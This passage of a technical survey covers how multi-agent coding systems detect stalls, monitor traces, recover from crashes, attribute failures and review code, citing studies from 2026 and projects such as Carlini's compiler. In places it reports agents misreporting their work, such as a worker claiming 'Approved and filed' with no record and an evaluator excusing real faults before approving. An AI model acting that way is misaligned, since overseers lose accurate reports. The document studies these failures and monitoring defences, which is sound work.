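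Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents often submitted the final result before other agents had replied, and more often in larger teams. The messaging tools didn't let them distinguish a slow reply from a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other indefinitely. A status such as "working, tests still running" would distinguish the two, provided the harness generates it without relying on the worker's own account.

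#### Loops and stalled runs

The simplest rule for catching loops is to stop an agent that makes the same tool call and gets the same result several times. For example, a worker that runs the same failing test five times without editing a file is probably stuck. But the rule can also wrongly stop a worker that checks every minute whether a build has finished, because each check returns the same result until the build is done.

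Rules based on progress are more selective. Zhao and colleagues' system, PROBE, records whether an agent's actions change anything in its workspace and compares this with the resources the agent has used. It also measures how much of the agent's activity is retries and how often the agent switches tools or goals. An agent that had used 200,000 tokens without changing a file or learning a new test result would stand out even if it never repeated a command. But an agent that reads code for an hour before making a small, correct repair would look much the same.

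Loops between agents are easier to miss, because each agent may be doing its own job sensibly. *MAESTRO* describes one system in which an agent repeatedly found the right answer and a planner repeatedly rejected it until time ran out. A limit on rejections would have ended the loop sooner, but it couldn't have shown that the planner was wrong.

A monitor can also look for runs that differ from normal ones, if it checks a feature that stays stable across normal runs. Ma and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same systems. The set of agents that contacted each other was similar from run to run, with an average overlap of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the contacts was less similar, at 0.65. An alarm for unusual order would therefore flag many normal runs, unless the harness fixes the order in advance.

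#### A model that reads the trace

Only a reader that understands the text can notice that a worker is fixing the wrong bug, or that it reported success after the tests failed. The number of tokens a monitoring agent processes depends on how often it reads the trace. If a worker takes 100 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens to the trace, a monitoring agent that rereads everything after each turn processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 10.1 million tokens, roughly as many as the worker. Reading after every tenth turn reduces this to 1.1 million, but a problem can then go unnoticed for up to ten turns. Providers often charge less for text that a model has processed before, which lowers the price in both cases.

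Pitre and colleagues tested whether a model can warn of an error one round before it begins. They compared a model judge with simple rules and with a small statistical model trained on how the agents' answers changed. The statistical model didn't see the text of the discussion at all. The table gives the results for agents agreeing too early:

| Method | Share of errors it warned of | Share of warnings that were right |
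|---|---|---|
| Warn whenever agents disagree | 97% | 45% |
| Model judge | 46% | 46% |
| Trained statistical model | 69% | 60% |

The rule caught nearly every error because it warned in almost every debate. The judge missed more than half of the errors, and its warnings were no more reliable than the rule's. The judge did much better at predicting that agents would fail to recover after answering "unknown", where 72% of its warnings were right, compared with 88% of the statistical model's. The test used only 304 debates, and Pitre and colleagues didn't measure whether acting on the warnings improved the answers. The results suggest that easily computed counts of what agents do can be more informative than another model's reading of what they write.

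Some failures aren't visible in the text of a trace. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, a worker reported "Approved and filed" when no approval record existed. That sentence looks the same whether it is true, mistaken or dishonest. A monitoring agent can check it only by looking for the record itself, so it needs access to the harness's logs and the state of the repository. It also needs to know how the run ended, because, as Ma and colleagues note, a judge reading only the text may mark an endless loop as successful if the right answer appears in it.

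Existing monitors are also weakest at detecting failed verification. *LumiMAS* mainly targets specification and misalignment failures, and largely leaves explicit checks on verification to future work. Yet incorrect verification was the failure mode that best separated failed from successful runs in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*.

### Retry, restart, reassign, roll back or stop

Once something has detected a problem, the harness or the coordinating agent has five main options:

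- Retry the failed step. This suits temporary faults, such as a lost network connection.
- Restart the agent with a fresh context, which removes old errors and abandoned ideas that may be misleading it.
- Reassign the task to another agent, for example because the first one crashed or lacks a necessary tool.
- Roll back to an earlier version that passed its checks, if the agent has damaged files that others need.
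- Stop and tell a person, if further attempts would waste money or could do harm.

A plain retry sometimes works because a model may answer differently the second time. Huang and colleagues resumed failed runs of one agent system from an earlier step, with nothing changed. This rescued 42.1% of the failed runs on school mathematics but only 1% of those on multiple-choice questions. A team should therefore measure how often retries succeed on its own tasks before it adopts anything more elaborate. Jarmak warns that retries add load to a shared service when its capacity has already fallen, and recommends capping them, spacing them at random intervals and reserving some capacity for recovery.

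A fresh context is more promising when the agent has settled on a wrong idea. Pitre and colleagues found that further rounds of discussion mostly preserved such ideas in their debates, so they suggest having agents reconsider the question independently. The new agent should still receive the facts the old one established, such as which tests failed. But if the brief contains the fault, every restart from it will repeat that fault.

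Files that Git tracks are easy to roll back, but a rollback doesn't withdraw a published package, unsend an email or restore a deleted database. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent had access to both a live database and the data needed to recover it. A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't remove that access, and backups protect against this kind of loss only if the agent can't access them.

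### Stale workers and repeated effects

Reassigning a task creates a new problem if the old worker isn't dead. Suppose worker A claims a task at 10:00 and its machine freezes two minutes later. The claim expires at 10:10 because A hasn't renewed it, and the harness gives the task to worker B. At 10:15 A's machine recovers. A has received no message about the change, so it finishes its work and pushes it, overwriting B's.

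The expiring claim, usually called a lease, kept the task from waiting for A forever, but it doesn't stop A from writing. Jarmak's solution is to number successive claims and store the current number in a record that survives a crash of any worker. A holds number 1 and B holds number 2. Whatever receives the changes, such as the repository's server, checks the number attached to each change against the record and rejects any change with an old number. B's changes still have to pass the usual tests and review, because the current number shows only that B owns the task.

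*PANDA* uses similar numbers when agents work in a chain. If an agent doesn't confirm that it has passed its work on, the previous agent reissues the task to a replacement with a higher number. When agents later detect two versions of the same chain, the older one ends. For code, a check at the repository is safer, because it blocks the outdated change even if no agent notices the duplicate.

Numbered claims don't prevent a worker from repeating something that has already taken effect. Imagine that a worker publishes a software package and crashes before recording that it has done so. The durable record shows an unfinished task, and the replacement publishes the package again. With a payment, the customer would pay twice. Jarmak's remedy has three steps:

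1. Before acting, the worker records what it intends to do, with a unique number for the operation.
2. It sends this number along with its request to the outside service.
3. After the service confirms, the worker records that the operation is complete.

If the worker crashes after step 2, its replacement finds the open record and sends the request again with the same number. A service that supports such numbers recognises the number and returns the earlier result instead of acting again. With other services, the replacement has to check what happened, for example by looking up whether the package version already exists, or leave the decision to a person.

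Recording completion before publishing wouldn't remove the gap, because a worker that crashed between the two steps would leave a record of a publication that never happened. Jarmak therefore recommends testing recovery by deliberately killing workers at five points, including between the outside effect and the record of it. Killing only idle workers wouldn't test the failure that the records are meant to handle.

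### How much recovery helps

Handling crashes produces the clearest gains. Laws and Nita-Rotaru made at least one agent crash during every task and compared *PANDA* with three other systems. *PANDA* completed every task, and the others completed none. A task counted as complete if the system gave any answer, right or wrong, but *PANDA*'s accuracy also held up. With a coordinating agent and full access to the source material, it scored 72.3 for accuracy with crashes, compared with 74.1 in a separate test without them. The tasks were questions about Wikipedia articles, so crashes could not leave half-edited files behind as they can in software development. The other systems had no working recovery for these crashes, so we can infer little from the comparison about how *PANDA* would perform against a harness that simply restarts crashed agents.

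The gains are smaller when the agent is running but has made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues' PROBE collects evidence from a failed coding run, diagnoses the cause and writes instructions for the next attempt. In one run on a cloud service, the agent had overlooked a wrong port setting and submitted its work too early. Besides diagnosing both mistakes, PROBE specified which setting to revisit, what to do, which result would confirm the repair and what conditions to meet before resubmitting. A filter withholds instructions that lack evidence or concern something the agent can't change.

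PROBE correctly diagnosed 168 of the 257 failed runs (65.37%), and 56 runs (21.79%) succeeded on the next attempt, compared with 24 for the best competing method. Many correct diagnoses evidently didn't lead to a repair, because the agent couldn't carry out the fix or the instructions weren't specific enough.

The benchmarks had already identified all 257 runs as failures. In everyday use, a silent failure wouldn't trigger recovery until somebody noticed it. The 21.79% is therefore a recovery rate for known failures, and the share of all failures repaired would be lower. If a company's monitors detected half of its failed runs, the same method would repair about 11% of the total.

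### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, and which step in the trace, caused a failed run. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) credits the formal version of this task to Who&When, a benchmark of annotated failure logs from the 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The benchmark's definition of a cause rests on what would have happened otherwise. Let *Y*(*t*) be 1 if the run would have succeeded with step *t* corrected, and 0 if it would still have failed. The decisive step is

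*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Y*(*t*) = 1

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

For example, a coordinating agent's brief at step 3 omits that all times are in UTC. At step 12 a worker uses local time, and at step 20 a reviewing agent passes the code. Correcting any of these steps would have saved the run, so the definition selects the earliest, step 3, and the coordinating agent. That is the right place to fix this fault, but the result leaves out the reviewing agent's failure to catch the error, and improving that agent might prevent many other failures. A company that uses attribution to decide what to fix should look at all the steps that could have saved the run.

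The best method in the 2025 paper identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the step responsible in 14.2%. Steps are harder to identify because a run has many more steps than agents. In a run with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess would find the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. Errors also tend to become visible long after they occur. In Jarmak's example, a single planning error caused four visible defects, and an investigator might mistake any of them for the cause.

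Later methods try to do more than read the trace once. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, A2P has a model reason about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. AgenTracer is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on runs in which its developers had planted faults or identified them by replay. Other methods use spectrum analysis, a debugging technique that compares failed runs with successful ones. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* adds a map of which agents can communicate with each other, which earlier methods mostly ignored. The map should help to rule out possible sources of an error, since an agent cannot have received the error directly from an agent that could not message it. In software teams, the map would also have to include shared files.

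PROBE found the cause of 65.37% of failures, which is among the stronger results of 2026, although finding the cause is easier than naming the exact step. The best rival diagnosed 21.79% correctly. If a correct diagnosis means choosing the engineers' category, always answering "didn't check the outcome" would have scored 32% (83 of 257), better than the rival. PROBE's lead over that fixed answer is still large, at 33 percentage points, but smaller than its 44-point lead over the rival.

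Models also disagree about causes. Ma and colleagues had three models judge the same final answers, using the same correct solutions and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had failed, but not on why. When a system apologised that its tools couldn't answer the question, one judge classed the reply as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. A company that uses a model to track its failures could therefore see its figures change because it switched judges.

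Replay offers a stronger test than another opinion. The harness restores the state just before a suspected error, replaces the faulty step and lets the run continue. Because a second attempt can succeed by luck, it should also continue from the same point without the correction. Huang and colleagues did both for local errors in seven set-ups, each with 50 failed runs:

| System and tasks | Rescued without a correction | Rescued with a correction |
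|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, multiple choice | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, multiple choice | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, multiple choice | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The effect was clear in the top four rows and uncertain in the others. On the olympiad problems, more than half of the runs that succeeded after a correction would probably have succeeded anyway, since 28% of runs recovered without one. A single successful replay is therefore weak evidence that an investigator has found the cause. In the long web tasks, correcting one local error hardly helped, possibly because those runs contained several others.

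None of the replays involved writing software in a repository. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one the agents used, wrote the corrections, so some of the gain may have come from its better reasoning and not from removing the error. Replaying a coding run would require restoring the files, the running services and other workers' changes as they were at the time, and repeating the run often enough to rule out luck.

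Replay and attribution both depend on a complete record. Agents often shorten their context by replacing old messages with a summary, and if an agent has already gone wrong, its summary may omit the step that caused the error. Jarmak recommends that the harness keep an append-only original record and produce any summaries as separate copies.

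## How reviewing agents judge finished work

A reviewing agent has to work out whether finished work is wrong, usually before anyone merges it. Failure attribution, by contrast, starts once somebody knows that a run has failed. The best reviewing agents of 2026 find most of the known bugs in a large open-source test set, but it is much less clear how often they flag sound code.

### What a reviewer has to work with

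Most reviewing agents receive the diff and the author's description of the change. Some also get the specification, access to the rest of the repository or a running copy of the program. Each of these can reveal different defects. Suppose a worker has added discount codes to an online shop:

| Material | A defect it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The diff | The code grants the discount when the order is below the minimum instead of above it |
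| The specification | The discount also applies to gift cards, which the requirements exclude |
| The surrounding code | An older function already subtracts the discount, so customers get it twice |
| The running program | Clicking "Apply" does nothing |

A reviewer that sees only the diff lacks information it needs to find many bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label known bugs from open-source projects, and it labeled 46.1% as visible in the diff. In two very large company repositories, the figure was 22.8%. The other bugs required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaves when it runs. Agents had 2.6 times the odds of finding a bug if it was visible in the diff.

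The author's description of a change can also mislead a reviewer. In a change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model that Yang and colleagues tested accepted a faulty condition, because a code comment and the description both stated what the code was supposed to do. In a change to the search software Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. A reviewer needs to know what the author intended, but it also has to test whether the code does it.

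### How it finds a defect and supports the finding

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents usually began with the diff and the project's history. They spent about three quarters of their turns reading and searching files and only 8% running code. Running code can settle questions that reading leaves open. When reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code. It reported that livestream pages produced video identifiers in only two of nine cases, a bug that other models missed.

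When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Many of the missed bugs depended on how other parts of the repository or an outside library behaved.

A finding also needs evidence that the author can check. A comment such as "this may fail on empty input" leaves the author to work out whether the input can be empty. A more useful comment names the line, the action that triggers the fault and the result. Some systems use separate agents to check findings, as Anthropic's Code Review service does in its verification step.

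OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a security review in which two conventional scanners search the code for suspicious patterns and a manager agent chooses specialist agents to investigate each result. Confirmed findings go into instructions for a coding agent, and a person can read the instructions before the repairs start. This design should remove many of the scanners' false alarms, but a vulnerability that both scanners overlook may never reach the specialists.

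### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system of three agents that built whole web applications over several hours. One agent, the generator, did the building, and another, the evaluator, reviewed its work. The engineer who designed the system had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also inclined to be generous, but making it sceptical was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

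The system worked in sprints, each of which covered one feature:

1. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It left out detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would affect everything built on top.
2. The generator proposed what it would build in the next sprint and how to verify it.
3. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two agents revised it until they agreed on what counted as done. Only then did the generator start coding.
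4. The generator built the feature, checked its own work and handed it over.
5. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, with a browser-control tool called Playwright. It also tested the server's responses and the contents of the database.
6. The evaluator graded the sprint for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a minimum score, and a sprint that fell below any of them failed. The generator then received a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

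Agreeing on the tests beforehand makes it harder for the generator to lower the standard to fit what it has built. One of the applications was a program for making retro video games, and the agreement for its third sprint, which covered the level editor, contained 27 criteria.

*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of Anthropic's post, gives two of the evaluator's findings. One criterion required a tool that fills a rectangle when the user drags the mouse, but the tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended. The evaluator reported that the code had a function for filling rectangles but never ran it. Someone skimming the diff could have seen that function and assumed the feature worked. In the second, users couldn't reorder the frames of an animation because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Both findings connect a failed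 criterion to its cause in the code, so the generator could start the repair immediately.

However, the agreement covers only what the agents think of. If the planner misunderstands the request, the evaluator will check the generator's work against the wrong specification.

The wording of the criteria can also shape the work in unexpected ways. In an earlier experiment on page design, the engineer gave the generator and the evaluator the same grading criteria, and the phrase "museum quality" in those criteria made the designs look more alike. Scores generally rose from one version to the next, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last.

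### What the evaluator cost and when it helped

The engineer also gave the request for a game maker to a single agent. According to a summary of Anthropic's figures on Nextpoint's website, the single agent ran for 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents ran for six hours and cost $200, over 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game that the engineer could play, although a wall in one level was too high to jump over.

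This comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, and the team had 18 times as long to build them. Anthropic reports only one run of each setup, and the system's own designer judged both. For $200, the engineer could have run the single agent about 22 times and kept the best result.

The evaluator did not work well at first. It found real faults, then argued that they weren't important and approved the work anyway. Its tests were also superficial and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for decisions that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions to address them. After several rounds, its grading seemed reasonable, though it still overlooked small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach. Anthropic doesn't report how often the evaluator excused faults before and after these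 changes.

These runs used Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application at the end of the build. Opus 4.6 could reliably complete many tasks where Opus 4.5 had needed correction, and on those the evaluator added cost for little benefit. The evaluator still helped with harder work. In a music program that took nearly four hours and $124.70 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button lit up without recording anything. It was less useful for judging the music, because Claude can't hear.

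An evaluator's value therefore depends on how often the generator fails. If 30 of 100 features have a serious fault, the evaluator has 30 chances to help. A better model might reduce that to two, while running the evaluator still costs about the same.

### Specialist reviewers at Cloudflare

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs on its own code. The company first gave a diff to one model and asked it to find bugs. The model produced vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

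In the current system, up to seven specialist agents review a change in parallel. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules and each project's instructions for coding agents. A coordinating agent judges and merges their findings, so it runs on the most capable models, while the documentation reviewer uses a cheaper model.

Each specialist reads the parts of the diff relevant to its field, along with a shared file of background information, and can search the repository. The harness removes files that would only distract the reviewers, such as most automatically generated code. It also strips certain tags from the author's description so nobody can disguise text in it as instructions to the coordinating agent.

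The specialists' instructions also list what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer reports flaws an attacker could exploit but leaves out theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the instructions, because developers soon ignore a reviewer that produces many speculative warnings.

A specialist marks each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. "Critical" means that the fault would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit it. The coordinating agent removes duplicates and findings it considers false or trivial, and reads the code itself when it is unsure. The remaining findings determine what happens to the change:

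| Remaining findings | Result |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | The system approves the change |
| Suggestions, or a few warnings without risk to production | It approves the change with comments |
| Several warnings that form a pattern of risk | It withdraws any earlier approval |
| Any critical finding or a risk to production | It blocks the merge |

When a developer pushes new commits, the system reviews the change again and repeats any problem that remains. If the developer replies "won't fix", the system treats the finding as resolved. If the developer disagrees, the coordinating agent reads the explanation and either accepts it or argues back. A person can also force approval by commenting "break glass".

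Small changes get fewer reviewers. A change of up to ten lines normally goes to one general reviewer and the coordinating agent, at an average cost of $0.20. Large changes and any that touch security-sensitive files go to the full group, which costs $1.68 on average. Half of all reviews finish within 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Anthropic's Code Review service is far slower and more expensive, but without a test of both on the same changes, we don't know whether its reviews are better.

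Cloudflare reports that the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in the month to 9 April 2026 and produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. The company praises the system's accuracy but publishes no measurement of it. Its account of the findings also contains an error, since the text lists security as the field with the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but the accompanying table shows 8.6% for code quality.

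Cloudflare is proudest that developers used "break glass" to override the reviewer on only 0.6% of pull requests. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because the percentage includes all the changes that the system approved, which needed no override. A developer facing a false alarm could also reply "won't fix" or change sound code to satisfy the reviewer, instead of overriding it.

Cloudflare acknowledges that its AI reviewers often don't know why a system has a particular design. They also can't confirm that every program relying on a changed interface still works, and they have trouble with bugs that depend on timing. The company doesn't regard them as a replacement for human review.

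### Why a good reviewer can still be wrong most of the time

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real defect that it passes, and a false alarm is sound work that it flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the defective changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 40 | 10 | 50 |
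| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The reviewer raises 135 flags, of which only 40 (30%) are correct, and misses 10 defects. Most flags are wrong because there are 19 sound changes for every defective one, so flagging even a small percentage of the sound changes produces many false flags.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

*dc* / (*dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

where *d* is the share of changes that are defective, *c* the share of defects the reviewer catches and *f* the share of sound changes it flags. Raising *c* from 80% to 90% in the example increases the share of correct flags only from 30% to 32%. Cutting *f* from 10% to 2% increases it to 68%, which helps to explain Cloudflare's emphasis on telling reviewers what to ignore.

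However, a more cautious reviewer may miss more problems. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes this as a basic trade-off among reviewing agents. Some keep their comments accurate but risk missing serious vulnerabilities, while others catch more but overwhelm developers with unhelpful comments.

Whether 30% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If people read only the flagged changes, which are 13.5% of the total, they see 40 of the 50 defects. At ten minutes per change, this takes 22.5 hours, compared with 167 hours to read every change. If flags block merges automatically, the reviewer holds up 95 sound changes and still lets 10 defective ones through.

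Better coding agents make this problem worse. If only 10 of 1,000 changes were defective, the same reviewer would flag 107 changes, and only 8 of those flags would be correct. A team's reviewer may therefore seem less reliable after the team upgrades its coding model, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

### How many known defects reviewers find

To estimate how many defects a reviewer catches, researchers need code with known defects. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the defects before the merge. People found the other half later, and the researchers traced each one to the change that introduced it.

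Agents reviewed the original changes without being told that the changes contained a bug, and ranked their comments by severity. Three language models then voted on whether any comment described the known bug. In its top five comments, Opus 5, the best reviewer, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had found later. Its average was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3.

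Results were up to 25.5% worse in the company repositories than in the open-source ones. Fewer of the company's bugs were visible in the diff, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the open-source bugs and their fixes may also have been in the models' training data, while the company's code was certainly not.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1%. The human figure reflects how many bugs of each kind are in the collection, not people's ability. The collection also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet. If those are harder to find, the true shares for both people and agents are lower than these figures.

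The results in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) look much worse. The best systems found only about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. But the strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, which is older than Opus 5. The simplest set-up tested made a single call to the model with only the diff, whereas Yang and colleagues' agents could search the whole repository and run its code. The one-third figure is therefore a poor guide to what the best current agents can do.

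Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the known defects, even though model judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A team that measured only usefulness would have missed this weakness. Usefulness is also hard to judge. When three developers rated 60 comments from another agent, one of the model judges agreed with the developers' majority rating on only 71.7%.

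*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI review tools raise the same problems as human reviewers. The researchers turned 234 of the human reviewers' comments into tests that failed on the original code. A coding agent then revised the code using only an AI tool's comments, and the tool got credit if the revised code passed the test. Claude Code scored 32.1% and Codex 20.1%. At least one of the four tools in the study got credit on 41.5% of the tests.

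These scores understate how many problems the tools noticed. About 82% of the tests examine the text of the code instead of running it, so a tool can notice a problem and still fail by suggesting a different repair. In one case, Claude Code correctly warned that a 200-character limit was too low but suggested a higher limit, while the human reviewer had wanted a field type without that limit. Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand and considered 77 useful. AI tools and people seem to notice partly different things. Yang and colleagues found that people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs.

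The number that matters most in the worked example is *f*, how often a reviewer flags a sound change. None of these benchmarks measures it, because every test case contains a known problem. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review in Yang and colleagues' tests, and most of them must have been about something other than the known bug. Some of those may have been correct and others false alarms.

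### Whether several reviewers find more

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a group of agents reviews better than one, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The table averages the results for bugs found before and after the merge:

| Arrangement | Bugs in the top five comments | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.3% | 1 |
| One agent told to report more and rank its findings | 62.7% | 0.9 |
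| A coordinating agent with subagents | 58.5% | 3.6 |
| Five independent reviews merged by another agent | 62.0% | 5.5 |

Changing the instructions helped as much as adding five reviews and cost less. Combining reviews from three different models was no better than combining three from the same model. The subagents found more of the bugs that people had discovered after the code was merged, but fewer of those caught before.

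This suggests that Cloudflare should have compared its specialists with one well-instructed agent, not just with its first crude attempt. The evidence is indirect, because the subagents didn't have fixed specialities and the benchmark doesn't cover documentation or company rules. The better instructions made hardly any difference to Opus 5, which already reported more than the other models, so teams need to repeat such comparisons when they change models.

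Reviewing agents found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. They also did worse on changes meant to fix a bug, possibly because they concentrated on whether the fix worked and overlooked new faults. Splitting a large change into smaller ones is therefore likely to help the reviewing agent as well as the human reader.

### What developers do with the comments

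Field studies use developers' reactions as a proxy for accuracy. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers wrote about half of all review comments, so the time developers spend on useless ones can add up.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined replies to CodeRabbit's comments in 239 public projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Of the comments about whether the code worked correctly, they rejected 35.8% as invalid, which includes false alarms, repetition and remarks unrelated to the change. Comments about style and structure more often conflicted with the project's practices.

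But these percentages cover only the 31,073 comments that received a reply, about 9% of the total. Developers may have acted on or ignored the other comments. They may also be more likely to reply when they disagree, since someone who agrees can just change the code.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) reported a far higher figure in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counting about 71% of 53,086 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex as useful. Most of these counted as useful because a person marked the discussion as resolved. Developers can do that after fixing the problem, but also to clear away a comment they disagree with, so neither study gives a reliable rate of false alarms.

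Both studies are more informative about what goes wrong. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, they most often said the suggestion was incorrect or the design was intentional. They were more likely to resolve comments that included replacement code and less likely to resolve long ones.

Accepting a suggestion doesn't guarantee better code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares adopted suggestions in 300 open-source projects and finds that those from AI agents increased the size and complexity of the code significantly more than those from people. Some of the extra code may be necessary error handling, but it also gives later reviewers more to read.

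A controlled experiment with expert developers, which Yang and colleagues cite, measured more directly how AI-generated reviews affect human reviewers. The experts who had these reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save any time. The AI's comments drew their attention to particular parts of the code, which can make reviewers less likely to notice a serious bug elsewhere.

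## Checks that do not rely on a model's judgement

A reviewing agent may give different verdicts on the same change, and it may misread a line in the same way as the agent that wrote it. A test gives the same answer on the same program every time, unless it depends on something like timing or a network connection, and it shares none of a model's habits of thought. However, like other fixed checks, it covers only what somebody specified:

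| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one | Inputs that nobody chose |
| Type checker | Rejects code that uses the wrong kind of value, such as text where a number belongs | Wrong values of the right kind |
| Static analysis | Searches the code for forbidden patterns without running it | Faults that match no pattern |
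| Reference implementation | Gives a trusted program the same job and compares the results | Faults that both programs share |
| Permission rule | Blocks an action, such as deleting a database | Bad work within the permitted limits |

Regehr (2026), a compiler-testing researcher, argues in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that coding agents can do good work on tightly constrained tasks but cannot be trusted where they are free to do something badly. An executable oracle is a program that checks whether a result is right. Two large projects in 2026 relied heavily on such programs.

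### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code, in this case C, into instructions for a processor. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines, written in the programming language Rust. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

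The project had no coordinating agent. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the repository. It claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes, pushed its own and deleted its task file. The harness then started a new session in a fresh container.

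Unlike Cursor's failed lock, which covered the whole task list, a forgotten claim in Carlini's system would block only one task.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added continuous integration with stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking existing code.

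He also designed the test output for agents. The tests printed only a few lines, to save room in the context window, and wrote the details to a log that agents could search. Agents can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could notice when its own change broke something. If 16 agents each run an independent 10%, together they cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

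### How failing tests divided the work

As long as hundreds of separate tests failed, each agent could pick a different one to fix, so the agents could divide much of the work without a planner. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. That was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug. Each fixed it and they overwrote one another's changes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

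Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it broke, the test could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. For example, if one of 1,024 files triggers a fault, halving the remaining candidates each round finds it in ten rounds.

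Agents with different selections now found different bugs in different files and could fix them in parallel. Later, some pairs of files failed together although each file worked separately. 1,024 files form 523,776 possible pairs, too many to try one by one. Carlini used delta debugging, which repeatedly removes part of a failing combination and restores the part if the failure disappears.

A coordinating agent could have assigned files to workers without GCC, but it wouldn't have known which files triggered the faults.

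### What the compiler's tests missed

Claude's compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three families of processors. It also compiles large programs such as PostgreSQL and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it fails on some projects, and even with all optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with them all off. The tools that turn its output into a finished program were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. He considers the compiler's Rust code reasonable but far below an expert's standard. He tried hard to fix several of these limits but did not fully succeed, because fixes and new features frequently broke something else.

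A test that only checks whether Linux starts would miss one gap in the agents' compiler. On the x86 processors common in PCs, Linux begins in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it passes this part to GCC, which Carlini calls cheating.

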